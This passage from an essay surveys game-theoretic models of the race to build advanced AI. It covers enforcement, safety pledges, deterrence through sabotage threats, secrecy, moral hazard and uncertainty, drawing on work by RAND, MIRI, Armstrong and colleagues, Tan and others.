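Some governments might prefer to stop only foreign projects. In the earlier payoff example, coming first is worth 100, a developer that races alone comes first 80% of the time, and the danger from racing lowers the racer's payoff by 10. Suppose the enforcer never stops one developer, the protected one, but stops its rival with probability q if the rival races.

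If its rival is cautious, the protected developer still does better by racing (70) than by being cautious (50), whatever the value of q. If its rival races, it can expect 40 + 50q from racing and 20 + 80q from caution, so it prefers caution only when q exceeds two thirds.

Even then, the protected developer would seldom have reason to be cautious. If it races, its rival gets 40 − 50q from racing and 20 from caution, so the rival chooses caution once q passes 0.4. The protected developer then races against a cautious rival. The two-thirds threshold matters only if the rival would race regardless of the consequences.

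| q | One-sided enforcer: outcome | Protected developer's payoff | Rival's payoff | Impartial enforcer: outcome | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both race | 45 | 35 | Both race | 39.5 |
| 0.3 | Both race | 55 | 25 | Both cautious | 50 |
| 0.5 | Only the protected developer races | 70 | 20 | Both cautious | 50 |
| 0.8 | Only the protected developer races | 70 | 20 | Both cautious | 50 |

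Under one-sided enforcement, no value of q makes both developers cautious. When q is 0.5, moving to an impartial enforcer lowers the protected developer's payoff by 20 and raises its rival's by 30. The net gain of 10 is the avoided danger from the project that would otherwise have raced. A company that asks its government to restrain only foreign developers may therefore be protecting its own prize, even if it gives safety as the reason.

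The example fits poorly with the strongest form of the second view. Caution against a racing rival is worth 20 + 80q under either enforcer, so a one-sided enforcer gives the protected developer just as much assurance. An impartial enforcer might also stop that developer if it races, and the chance of this has to exceed 25% before the developer will be cautious towards a cautious rival. An impartial enforcer therefore works partly by deterring the developer it reassures. It needn't be equally likely to stop both sides, so a 30% chance for one and a 90% chance for the other would be enough.

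Assurance can work without any such deterrence if the danger is large and falls on everyone. Suppose that racing by either side harms both by 40, as with the shared danger in the RAND game, and that stopping the rival removes the danger from the rival's project. If the rival is cautious, the protected developer gets 80 − 40 = 40 by racing and 50 by caution. If the rival races, the developer gets 10 + 50q by racing and 120q − 20 by caution, so caution is better once q exceeds about 0.43. Above that level, the developer is cautious whatever the rival does, even though nobody threatens its own project.

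How much impartiality adds to a protected developer's caution thus depends on how the developer weighs the danger against the prize. A developer that fears the technology more than it wants to win needs only a promise that the enforcer will stop its rival's dangerous training. One that would race even against a careful rival must also believe that the enforcer would stop it too. Governments can't easily tell which kind they are dealing with, which is a good reason to apply the rules to every developer.

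### Pledges with penalties attached

Anthropic's promise to be careful if its competitors are careful resembles a strategy in an older model of the race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing best. It compares penalties for all unsafe work with penalties only for developers who break a safety pledge.

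In their main example, a race takes 100 rounds on average. A safe developer pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The developers share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins 10,000, split evenly if they tie. An unsafe developer loses all its gains with probability r. These numbers give the following average payoffs per round.

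| Own choice | Opponent's choice | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 152.4(1 − r) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 77(1 − r) |

Per round, two safe developers each get 50 from the prize and 2 from the market, minus a cost of 1. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so each gets 75 per round from the prize.

Both developers are better off safe when 51 exceeds 77(1 − r), which requires r above about 0.34. But unsafe behaviour tends to spread until r reaches about 0.78, because an unsafe developer earns so much against a safe one. Between these values, developers end up racing although they would all gain from being safe. Below 0.34, they gain from speed, so a regulator that slows them down makes them worse off.

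Penalties in this model reduce the offender's speed. If an outside institution cuts the speed of every unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5, safe developers overtake them, and safe behaviour spreads even when the risk is so low that speed is beneficial. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Cutting the speed by only 0.5 causes less over-regulation but leaves more unsafe behaviour where safety is needed. A regulator could avoid the problem by punishing only when the risk is high, but it would need to know the risk early in a technology's life, when there is little data.

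The alternative is to let developers choose whether to pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and nobody punishes a developer for refusing. There are five strategies:

- A developer can pledge and keep its word if the opponent pledges too, but act unsafely otherwise.
- It can do the same and also punish an opponent that breaks a pledge, which slows the punisher as well.
- It can pledge and then cheat.
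- It can refuse to pledge and openly act unsafely.
- It can refuse to pledge but be safe anyway.

When an institution handles the punishment, the second strategy disappears, and pledge-keepers no longer have to slow themselves down to enforce the rules. The pledges work because pledge-keepers act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to pledge. With r at 0.5, a refuser gets 38.5 per round against a pledger, while two pledgers get 51 each, less a small deduction for making the pledge. With r at 0.2, open racing yields 61.6, so developers refuse to pledge and take the risk.

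When developers enforce pledges on each other, those who race openly dominate at low risk, those who keep their pledges and punish violators dominate at intermediate risk, and those who are safe without a pledge dominate at high risk. Some developers who break their pledges survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues find broadly similar results when an institution does the punishing. The model therefore supports penalties for broken pledges, but it only modestly supports the idea that the enforcer must be outside the race.

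The arrangement is also less useful against a reckless rival than it first appears. A developer that puts r at 0.2 will refuse to pledge even if everyone else puts r at 0.5. No institution will stop that developer, and the others can only race it. Similarly, Anthropic's appendix releases the company from its promise to delay if a competitor declines to be careful.

The model also includes only the developers' own gains, leaving out the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Suppose instead that a disaster reduced each developer's payoff by a further ten times the prize, or 1,000 per round on the same scale. Two unsafe developers would then do better than two safe ones only if r were below about 2.4%. Concern about suppressing beneficial speed is reasonable for an ordinary commercial technology, but much harder to justify for systems that might cause a catastrophe, unless regulators can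 be very confident that the risk is small.

### How the MIRI agreement would treat outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favour acting against refusers. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The coalition would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would have to approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could make the limits ineffective, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given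 capability by about two thirds each year.

The coalition could encourage states to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and it could impose economic sanctions on those that remained reluctant. Outsiders would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If an outsider still pursued superintelligence, members would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

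Scher and colleagues think a deal between the United States and China that did nothing about other countries would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next closest developer caught up. Stopping outsiders would therefore help make it safe for members to stop. An American developer that trusted the coalition would not have to race a company in a third country to build superintelligence first.

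The agreement is more impartial than a threat from a state that keeps racing. In the one-sided example, the exposed rival gets 20 because it holds back while the protected developer races ahead. Under the agreement, the coalition's leaders would hold back too, so an outsider that complied would not be giving them the prize. But outsiders would lose access to chips before doing anything dangerous, while members could keep theirs under inspection. The United States and China would also be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. Other governments might well suspect the two countries of protecting their position.

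The assurance that rivals would be stopped would be weakest for China, the rival American developers mention most, because no third party would enforce the agreement between it and the United States. Each country would check the other's compliance independently, and if one openly broke the agreement, the other would have to lead the response. It might have little time to respond, because Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing chips so that people could go on using current AI. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding before it could race again, but they chose the more permissive version as a compromise between safety and its drawbacks. They also accept that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

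## The case that threats make the race faster and more secret

Critics of deterrence think threats would lead to more of the secret projects that worry the MIRI researchers, and give developers a reason to finish them sooner. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued much of this in 2025 in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later returned to the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposed an alternative.

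### Finishing before anyone can intervene

Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to prevent the attack. A threatened developer therefore has a reason to shorten the time during which others can stop it.

The payoff example from the first section shows when this matters. In that example, racing alone is worth 80, minus 10 for the danger, and mutual caution is worth 50. Suppose that once a project crosses the trigger, a third party has a 10% chance of stopping it each month until it can no longer be stopped.

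| Months within reach | Chance of being stopped (q) | Value of racing against a cautious rival | Value if hurrying doubles the danger to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.72 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 48.3 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 62.0 | 52.0 |

A developer that needs at least three months to finish still does better by being cautious. One that needs only two months does better by racing, unless hurrying makes the project much more dangerous. So hurrying defeats the threat only if it saves a lot of time compared with how long the third party takes to act. But a developer that is going to race anyway gains from every month it saves, and it will save some of that time by skipping safety work.

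If a hostile state would attack any advanced project, however careful, then every such project has a reason to hurry. With a 3% chance of attack each month, a careful project that takes 24 months has a 48% chance of finishing before it is attacked, while a rushed one that takes 12 months has a 69% chance.

The hurry argument requires a moment after which intervention no longer works. Without one, the third party could still shut the project down after it had succeeded, so the developer would gain little by finishing early. Mazarr's own forecast makes such a moment unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he expects many of its advantages to take years to become tangible, so no single step would give one country absolute dominance. Delaney likewise says that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between the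 two countries is what matters. The hurry argument therefore works mainly against people who expect a sudden leap, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Mazarr can consistently use it against them, but he can't also treat hurrying as a major danger in the gradual world he predicts.

James Fearon raises a further doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited at RAND. He argues that AGI would give nobody a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten the winner's data centres after the race ended.

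A project can get beyond reach in more ordinary ways, though. Its owner might spread the work over many sites or move it underground. A cloud provider can't prevent training by refusing service after the customer has finished it and copied the weights elsewhere. Developers could also hurry to reach a point where they can't be stopped even if no such point exists. Mueller stresses in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its actual state.

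Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Even if Kreps is right, threats would probably not produce the race she wants, because a developer hurrying to escape sabotage would have strong reason to avoid transparency.

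### Hiding the project

A threatened developer can also make itself harder to find or damage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States, instead of accepting a standoff, could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects, and deliberately make their progress difficult for others to judge. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed limits. It would also preserve the chance of a decisive American victory.

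Suppose that a third party has a 0.3 chance of stopping a developer that races openly and a 0.1 chance of stopping one that races in secret, and that hiding lowers the developer's payoff by 5. Against a cautious rival, the developer gets 46 from racing openly, 50 from caution and 57 from racing in secret. It therefore hides because of the threat, and its rival has the same incentive. If the rival races in secret, the developer gets only 28 from caution and 34.5 from racing in secret. Both developers end up with 34.5, but each would have had 40 without the threat.

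In this example, the threat doesn't slow the race. It makes both developers worse off, and a cautious developer loses the assurance it needs because its rival's project is hard to find. But if the third party could stop a hidden project with a probability above about 0.19, secret racing would be worth less than mutual caution, and the threat would restrain developers again.

A large project might be hard to keep hidden. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that other countries would notice its energy use and track the movements of prominent researchers. Despite wartime secrecy, even the Manhattan Project lost critical information to foreign spies. A rival might therefore discover that a project existed without knowing how advanced it was, which would make secrecy less useful to the developer and more dangerous for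 everyone. Wildeford and Delaney think that advances in distributed computing could allow projects to develop in relative secrecy, but that a rival might misjudge an AI's offensive capabilities even if the work was visible.

Mazarr himself recommends some of the same measures. His plan would hide and disperse parts of the American AI system so that nobody could disable it in a surprise attack, while American intelligence learned as much as possible about Chinese work. If China adopted the same plan, each country would try to learn more about the other's work while hiding more of its own. So governments might conceal their projects even without a declared policy of sabotage, if they feared an attack. His essay does include a warning that threats encourage secrecy, but it appears in a summary of his proposal that he asked ChatGPT to write and then endorsed.

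### When stopping costs as much as being stopped

Threats may also fail against a determined state. According to the RAND argument that Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer, such a state loses its programme if it halts or is attacked, but has at least some chance of keeping it if it continues.

In the payoff example, caution is worth 50 because a cautious developer keeps working and still has an even chance of coming first. If obeying the third party meant giving up while the rival carried on, caution would be worth nothing, and racing would be the better choice until q passed 0.875 instead of 0.25. Few governments could make a rival believe that sabotage was that likely to succeed. An extra penalty of 20 on a stopped project would lower the threshold only to 0.7.

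The argument is therefore strong against an enforcer that demands a complete halt from one side. It is much weaker if developers can comply and still do less dangerous work, as MAIM roughly allows by reserving the most severe threats for an intelligence recursion. If the rival must also stop, a state that mainly fears domination keeps what it cares about most, because nobody overtakes it. Rehman and his colleagues are right that a threat needs to leave its target something worth protecting.

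Politics can make a threat harder to obey than the example suggests. Wildeford and Delaney expect that some Americans would see negotiating under a Chinese threat as weakness and giving in to blackmail. A president might find it easier to survive covert sabotage politically, since the public need never hear about it, than to halt publicly at China's request. A threat that China made privately might therefore be easier to obey than an announced one, but it wouldn't reassure cautious developers elsewhere, because they wouldn't know about it.

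### Mistaken attacks

The most serious objection is that threats could start a war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress that would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious point at which to launch one. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and he and his colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

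A threat can be too weak to deter and still be dangerous, so it is consistent to say both that nobody will believe a threat and that it will bring both countries to the brink of war. When q is 0.1 in the payoff example, both developers race, and there is a 19% chance that the third party attacks at least one of them. When q is 0.2, both still race, and the chance rises to 36%. Above 0.25, both are cautious, so a well-informed third party has nothing to attack. If governments can only make partly credible threats, they may cause more attacks without reducing racing.

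Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to sabotage an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals as evidence that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger a response. But if those statements deter cyberattacks on critical American infrastructure, they may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

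Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

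If war is unlikely, the critics' worst outcome is less likely, but so is the attack that is supposed to deter a racing state. The comparison between the two kinds of attack weakens the case for deterrence further, because it suggests that the most likely attacker is a state that has already won and wants to keep everyone else out. If developers and their governments expected this, they would have more to gain from being first, since the winner could stop the others, and more to lose from being second. A state that had fallen behind could have particularly strong reasons to hide its project.

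Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world might also make leaders more willing to attack. Publicising a policy of deterrence requires this kind of explanation.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard occurs when a party takes more risks because it expects someone else to bear or prevent the consequences. This is a familiar worry about alliances, where a state that trusts a powerful protector may provoke a neighbour it would otherwise leave alone. Similarly, a rebel group might start a fight it can't win by itself if it expects foreign troops to intervene on humanitarian grounds. An AI developer might also take less care if it expected a government to step in before anything went badly wrong.

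How far this applies depends on what the developer loses when a third party intervenes. Suppose the danger from racing lowers the racer's payoff by 35. With nobody to intervene, racing alone is worth 80 − 35 = 45, so the developer prefers caution, which is worth 50. Now suppose a third party stops the project with probability q, in time to prevent the harm, but the developer also loses the prize. Racing is then worth 45(1 − q), which is never more than 45, so the prospect of being stopped doesn't tempt this developer to race.

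Suppose instead that the third party interrupts dangerous training, helps repair the problem and lets the developer continue. If the chance of a timely rescue is m, racing is worth 80 − 35(1 − m), which beats caution once m exceeds about 0.14. A 50% chance of rescue raises the value of racing to 62.5. Such a commitment is much closer to insurance than to deterrence, and it would create a serious moral hazard even if the rescuer were fairly unreliable. To avoid this, a government could make a developer forfeit its lead or pay a penalty whenever intervention was needed.

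Alliances offer a closer comparison when a government protects its own developers from foreign sabotage. Suppose an American developer believes that if it races, it has a 0.3 chance of losing its project to sabotage, and that a promise of American retaliation halves this to 0.15. The value of racing against a cautious rival then rises from 46 to 58, so the developer switches from caution to racing. The promise would weaken any restraint the foreign threat had provided, even if the American government made it to preserve peace.

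The comparison with an ally or a rebel group also has limits. An ally that draws its protector into a war usually gets some help fighting it, whereas an enforcer that stops reckless projects acts against the risk-taker. A developer that slows down because it expects the enforcer to restrain its rival isn't taking more risk. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a problem when protection is one-sided or a rescue carries no penalty.

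### Whether these dangers would exist anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to several of these criticisms by arguing that the dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone has declared a policy. They see deterrence as a way to organise a threat that already exists.

Other writers who are much more hostile to racing support part of this argument. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of a great-power war unless its rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can win. They also say that a race would have to be quick and secret even without a declared threat. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a side that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might respond in extreme ways.

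This reply is strongest against the argument about mistaken attacks. If governments will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, a cautious developer can use a declared trigger to learn what it has to avoid. If the threat is undeclared, the developer may hide its work or rush just because it doesn't know what would make it safe.

The reply works less well if governments don't yet see the race this way. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best models and nobody sees a strategic defeat approaching. If that is accurate, a loud American declaration that superintelligence justifies sabotage could create a fear that doesn't exist now. Hendrycks and Khoja assume instead that Chinese analysts already understand the stakes as well as American ones do, and the reply depends on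 that factual assumption.

It also doesn't cover every kind of third party. Two nuclear powers may threaten each other's projects without saying so, but a cloud provider or domestic regulator poses no comparable threat until someone empowers and instructs it to act. If a developer rushes to finish training before a new law takes effect, or moves its work to a provider that monitors less, the commitment to intervene has caused that behaviour. The hurry and secrecy therefore count fully against commitments by these third parties. The critics' most serious charge, the risk of war, hardly applies to them, since a cloud provider that refuses a customer is unlikely to start one.

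### What the critics would do instead

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence gathering and continue investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple. Mazarr thinks this is closer to the real source of nuclear peace, which was that both sides' weapons could survive a first strike.

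In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach, also inspired by the Cold War. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rapidly evolving AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to be able to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and don't intend the strategy to win the race or limit its pace.

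Resilience might still affect racing by making second place more tolerable. RAND research suggests that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could let firms or countries that don't reach advanced AI first pull ahead later. In the payoff example, halving the first-mover advantage from 100 to 50 lowers the deterrence threshold from 0.25 to 0.125. Cutting the advantage to about a third makes caution the better response to a cautious rival, even without a threat.

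But resilience also makes accidents less harmful, which could encourage a developer to take risks. If it halved both the first-mover advantage and the danger that the racer bears, the threshold would return to 0.25. The effect on racing depends on whether resilience reduces the advantage by more than the danger, and a programme designed mainly to survive disasters could easily reduce the danger by more.

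In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address a rival's fear more directly by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. A sacrifice made now to show restraint would achieve little on its own, because a state that planned to dominate others would willingly make it too. Such a state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack before it is ready.

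A promise with a penalty for breaking it is better in principle, but the penalty has to be larger than what the state could gain by domination. Public disapproval probably wouldn't be enough, since voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer have the power to do so. Patell and Guest find it more promising for the United States to place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its promise, although even this penalty might be too small. A rival that trusts the current government may also fear that its leaders will change their minds or that an election will replace them.

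The United States would be more convincing if it made domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refused to help with it. But nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A foreign government would also have to verify that the systems it had inspected were the only powerful ones, and that they wouldn't help build successors without the same limits.

Patell and Guest think rivals' uncertainty makes restraint more feasible, so partial reassurance may be enough. To illustrate with invented figures, a rival might see a 50% chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 60% chance that this country would be the United States, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use its power to destroy the rival. Together, these give a 15% chance that the United States destroys the rival. If reassurance lowered the third figure to 25%, the overall chance would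 fall to 7.5%, and a government that would risk war only above 10% would no longer attack.

This kind of restraint could also slow the race somewhat, since foreign governments that feel threatened may develop AI more recklessly to keep up, as Patell and Guest note. But it concerns how a country uses AI once it has it. A promise of good behaviour, however sincere, does not reassure a rival that fears the United States will lose control of its AI, so that rival still has a reason to intervene.

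A state that expects its rival to deploy advanced AI soon faces what some writers on AI governance call the rival AI deployment problem. It could accept the deployment, threaten the rival or negotiate conditions in advance. An agreement could require strong evidence that the system is aligned and settle which purposes it may serve, so that the other side had less reason to fear an accident or domination. The two sides could monitor each other's computing power, or build in technical controls that let either of them pause certain work.

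Such an agreement would address more of the rival's fears than restraint alone, but the states would have to complete it while one of them was close to winning and had the least reason to accept limits. It would still need a credible threat behind it, but one tied to conditions both states had accepted.

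## What race models say about uncertainty

In the payoff example so far, a developer knows everything except whether somebody will stop it. Real developers are also unsure how close their rivals are and how dangerous the technology is. Game theorists have studied those two uncertainties much more than uncertainty about intervention. Their results are easy to misapply, because learning more about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

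### How close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, always builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

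µ measures how much teams differ in ability. Cutting safety gains a team little when µ is large, but it is the main way to win when µ is small.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The last case is the easiest to work through. Suppose that the leading team's capability is Δ higher than that of the second team, and that the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives

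s = Δ/e.

With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Choosing a higher level would invite the second team to overtake. If its lead is large enough, the leader can choose complete safety without this risk.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
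|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has no special reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading companies presumably know more about where they stand, so the last two columns are more relevant to them.

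When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When they also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will gamble if they are close in capability, which is why the risk doubles from 15% to 30% in the third row. But in the fourth row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, knowing each other's capabilities reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

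An enforcer could also change the risk by changing the number of teams. With full enmity, µ at 3 and everyone's capabilities known, the chance of disaster is 30% with two teams and 40% with three. When teams know only their own capabilities, adding a team can lower the risk instead. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.7% with three, because a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

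These results rest on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Two states face the same choices and payoffs as before, but luck also affects who wins. A state whose score is higher by g wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mg)),

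where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

A state gains from cutting safety only if small leads matter. If two equally capable states with full enmity both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9 and m is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52.5% and its expected payoff falls to 0.47. If m is 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning to about 65% and its expected payoff to 0.58.

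States that learn each other's capabilities may therefore discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities make the race safer than private ones when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that. In a race where luck matters, even closely matched states see little point in taking risks. But if capabilities are private, a state that suspects it is behind never learns that its position is hopeless, so it keeps taking risks.

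Openness may make little difference to risk even when decisiveness is high. At the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. Raising µ to 3 lowers the risk to 13% with private capabilities and 27% with public ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it was ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The rush to catch up fits the idea that a state takes risks when it thinks it is behind. The episode fits less well with the idea that a state relaxes when it discovers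 it has a wide lead, because the United States had over 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. The example also relies on the number of weapons a country built, which is a poor measure of how much safety it gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap between the two sides lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard does not use risky technology until it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

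These findings complicate Hendrycks and Khoja's advice that states should let rivals verify what they are doing. If a small lead starts to grow quickly as AI research approaches full automation, the race could become very decisive. In these models, two states that then learned they were level would become much less careful. A third party could reduce this danger by collecting the information and sharing only part of it. Inspectors might report only whether a project had crossed the trigger, not how far ahead it was.

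Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, as it would if both sides were running risky tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities can choose 45% less safety than if only the winner's safety mattered. Stopping a project with no chance of winning from running dangerous tests could therefore still make the leader more careful.

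### How dangerous the technology is

Teams in both models know exactly how much danger they are accepting, because they choose it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a danger that the players share and asks whether a greater one would make them hold back. Two states can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Deployment costs I. The AGI turns out to be safe with probability π, and is then worth V to the leader. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are

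leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether or not a state leads, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π. If I is 10 and π is 0.8, V must exceed 12.5, whether D, the loss from disaster, is 100 or 1,000.

A state that looked only at its own expected gain would wait much longer. Deploying is worth more than nothing only when V exceeds

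[I + (1 − π)D]/π,

which is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000. Between the two thresholds, states deploy although they expect to lose by it. If V is 30 and D is 100, for example, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

Tan's result depends on his assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys, and that the danger is the same whoever does it. The same holds in the RAND prisoner's dilemma when a country expects its rival to race. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth zero and D would count in full. Tan also compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work, although the probability of safety in his model grows with research time. The model shows why a state might refuse to go second, but it can't show how long two states would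 hold off if each believed the other was willing to.

Beliefs about danger do affect the decision when a state thinks its own work is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 20% if it deploys and 30% if its rival does. If D is 100, going first reduces its expected loss by 10, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment. It would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger D strengthens its incentive to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and thinks the heads of several leading AI companies have justified racing in this way. So the developers who fear disaster most may race hardest if they also distrust their rivals.

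Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Jeremie and Edouard Harris think a deadly accident would probably lead to negotiations. Both could be right, depending on what the accident changes. An accident that only taught developers that AI was dangerous would not change Tan's threshold, but one that made governments more willing to intervene would change what a developer could expect from waiting.

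Root models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, with economic growth as the payoff. In the first game, which they play only once, mutual cooperation produces the highest growth, but sabotage is the better policy for each country, so both choose it. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

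An example with invented payoffs shows why it matters that the risks accumulate. Each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If any sabotage exposes both countries to a loss of 2, whether one or both sabotage, a lone saboteur gets only 2, so cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation. Sabotage is still the best reply to sabotage, because it yields −1 instead of −2. If instead each country's sabotage adds its own loss of 2 to both, replying to sabotage with sabotage yields −3 and cooperating yields −2, so cooperation is better whatever the other country does. A state can therefore reduce the danger by holding back when each side's conduct adds to the total, but not in Tan's model, where the danger comes from one deployment that will happen anyway.

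In Root's first game, each country sabotages the other no matter what the other does, so neither can protect itself by being cautious. This result gives some support to the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects, but none to the hope that sabotage will restrain racing.

### Whether anyone will intervene

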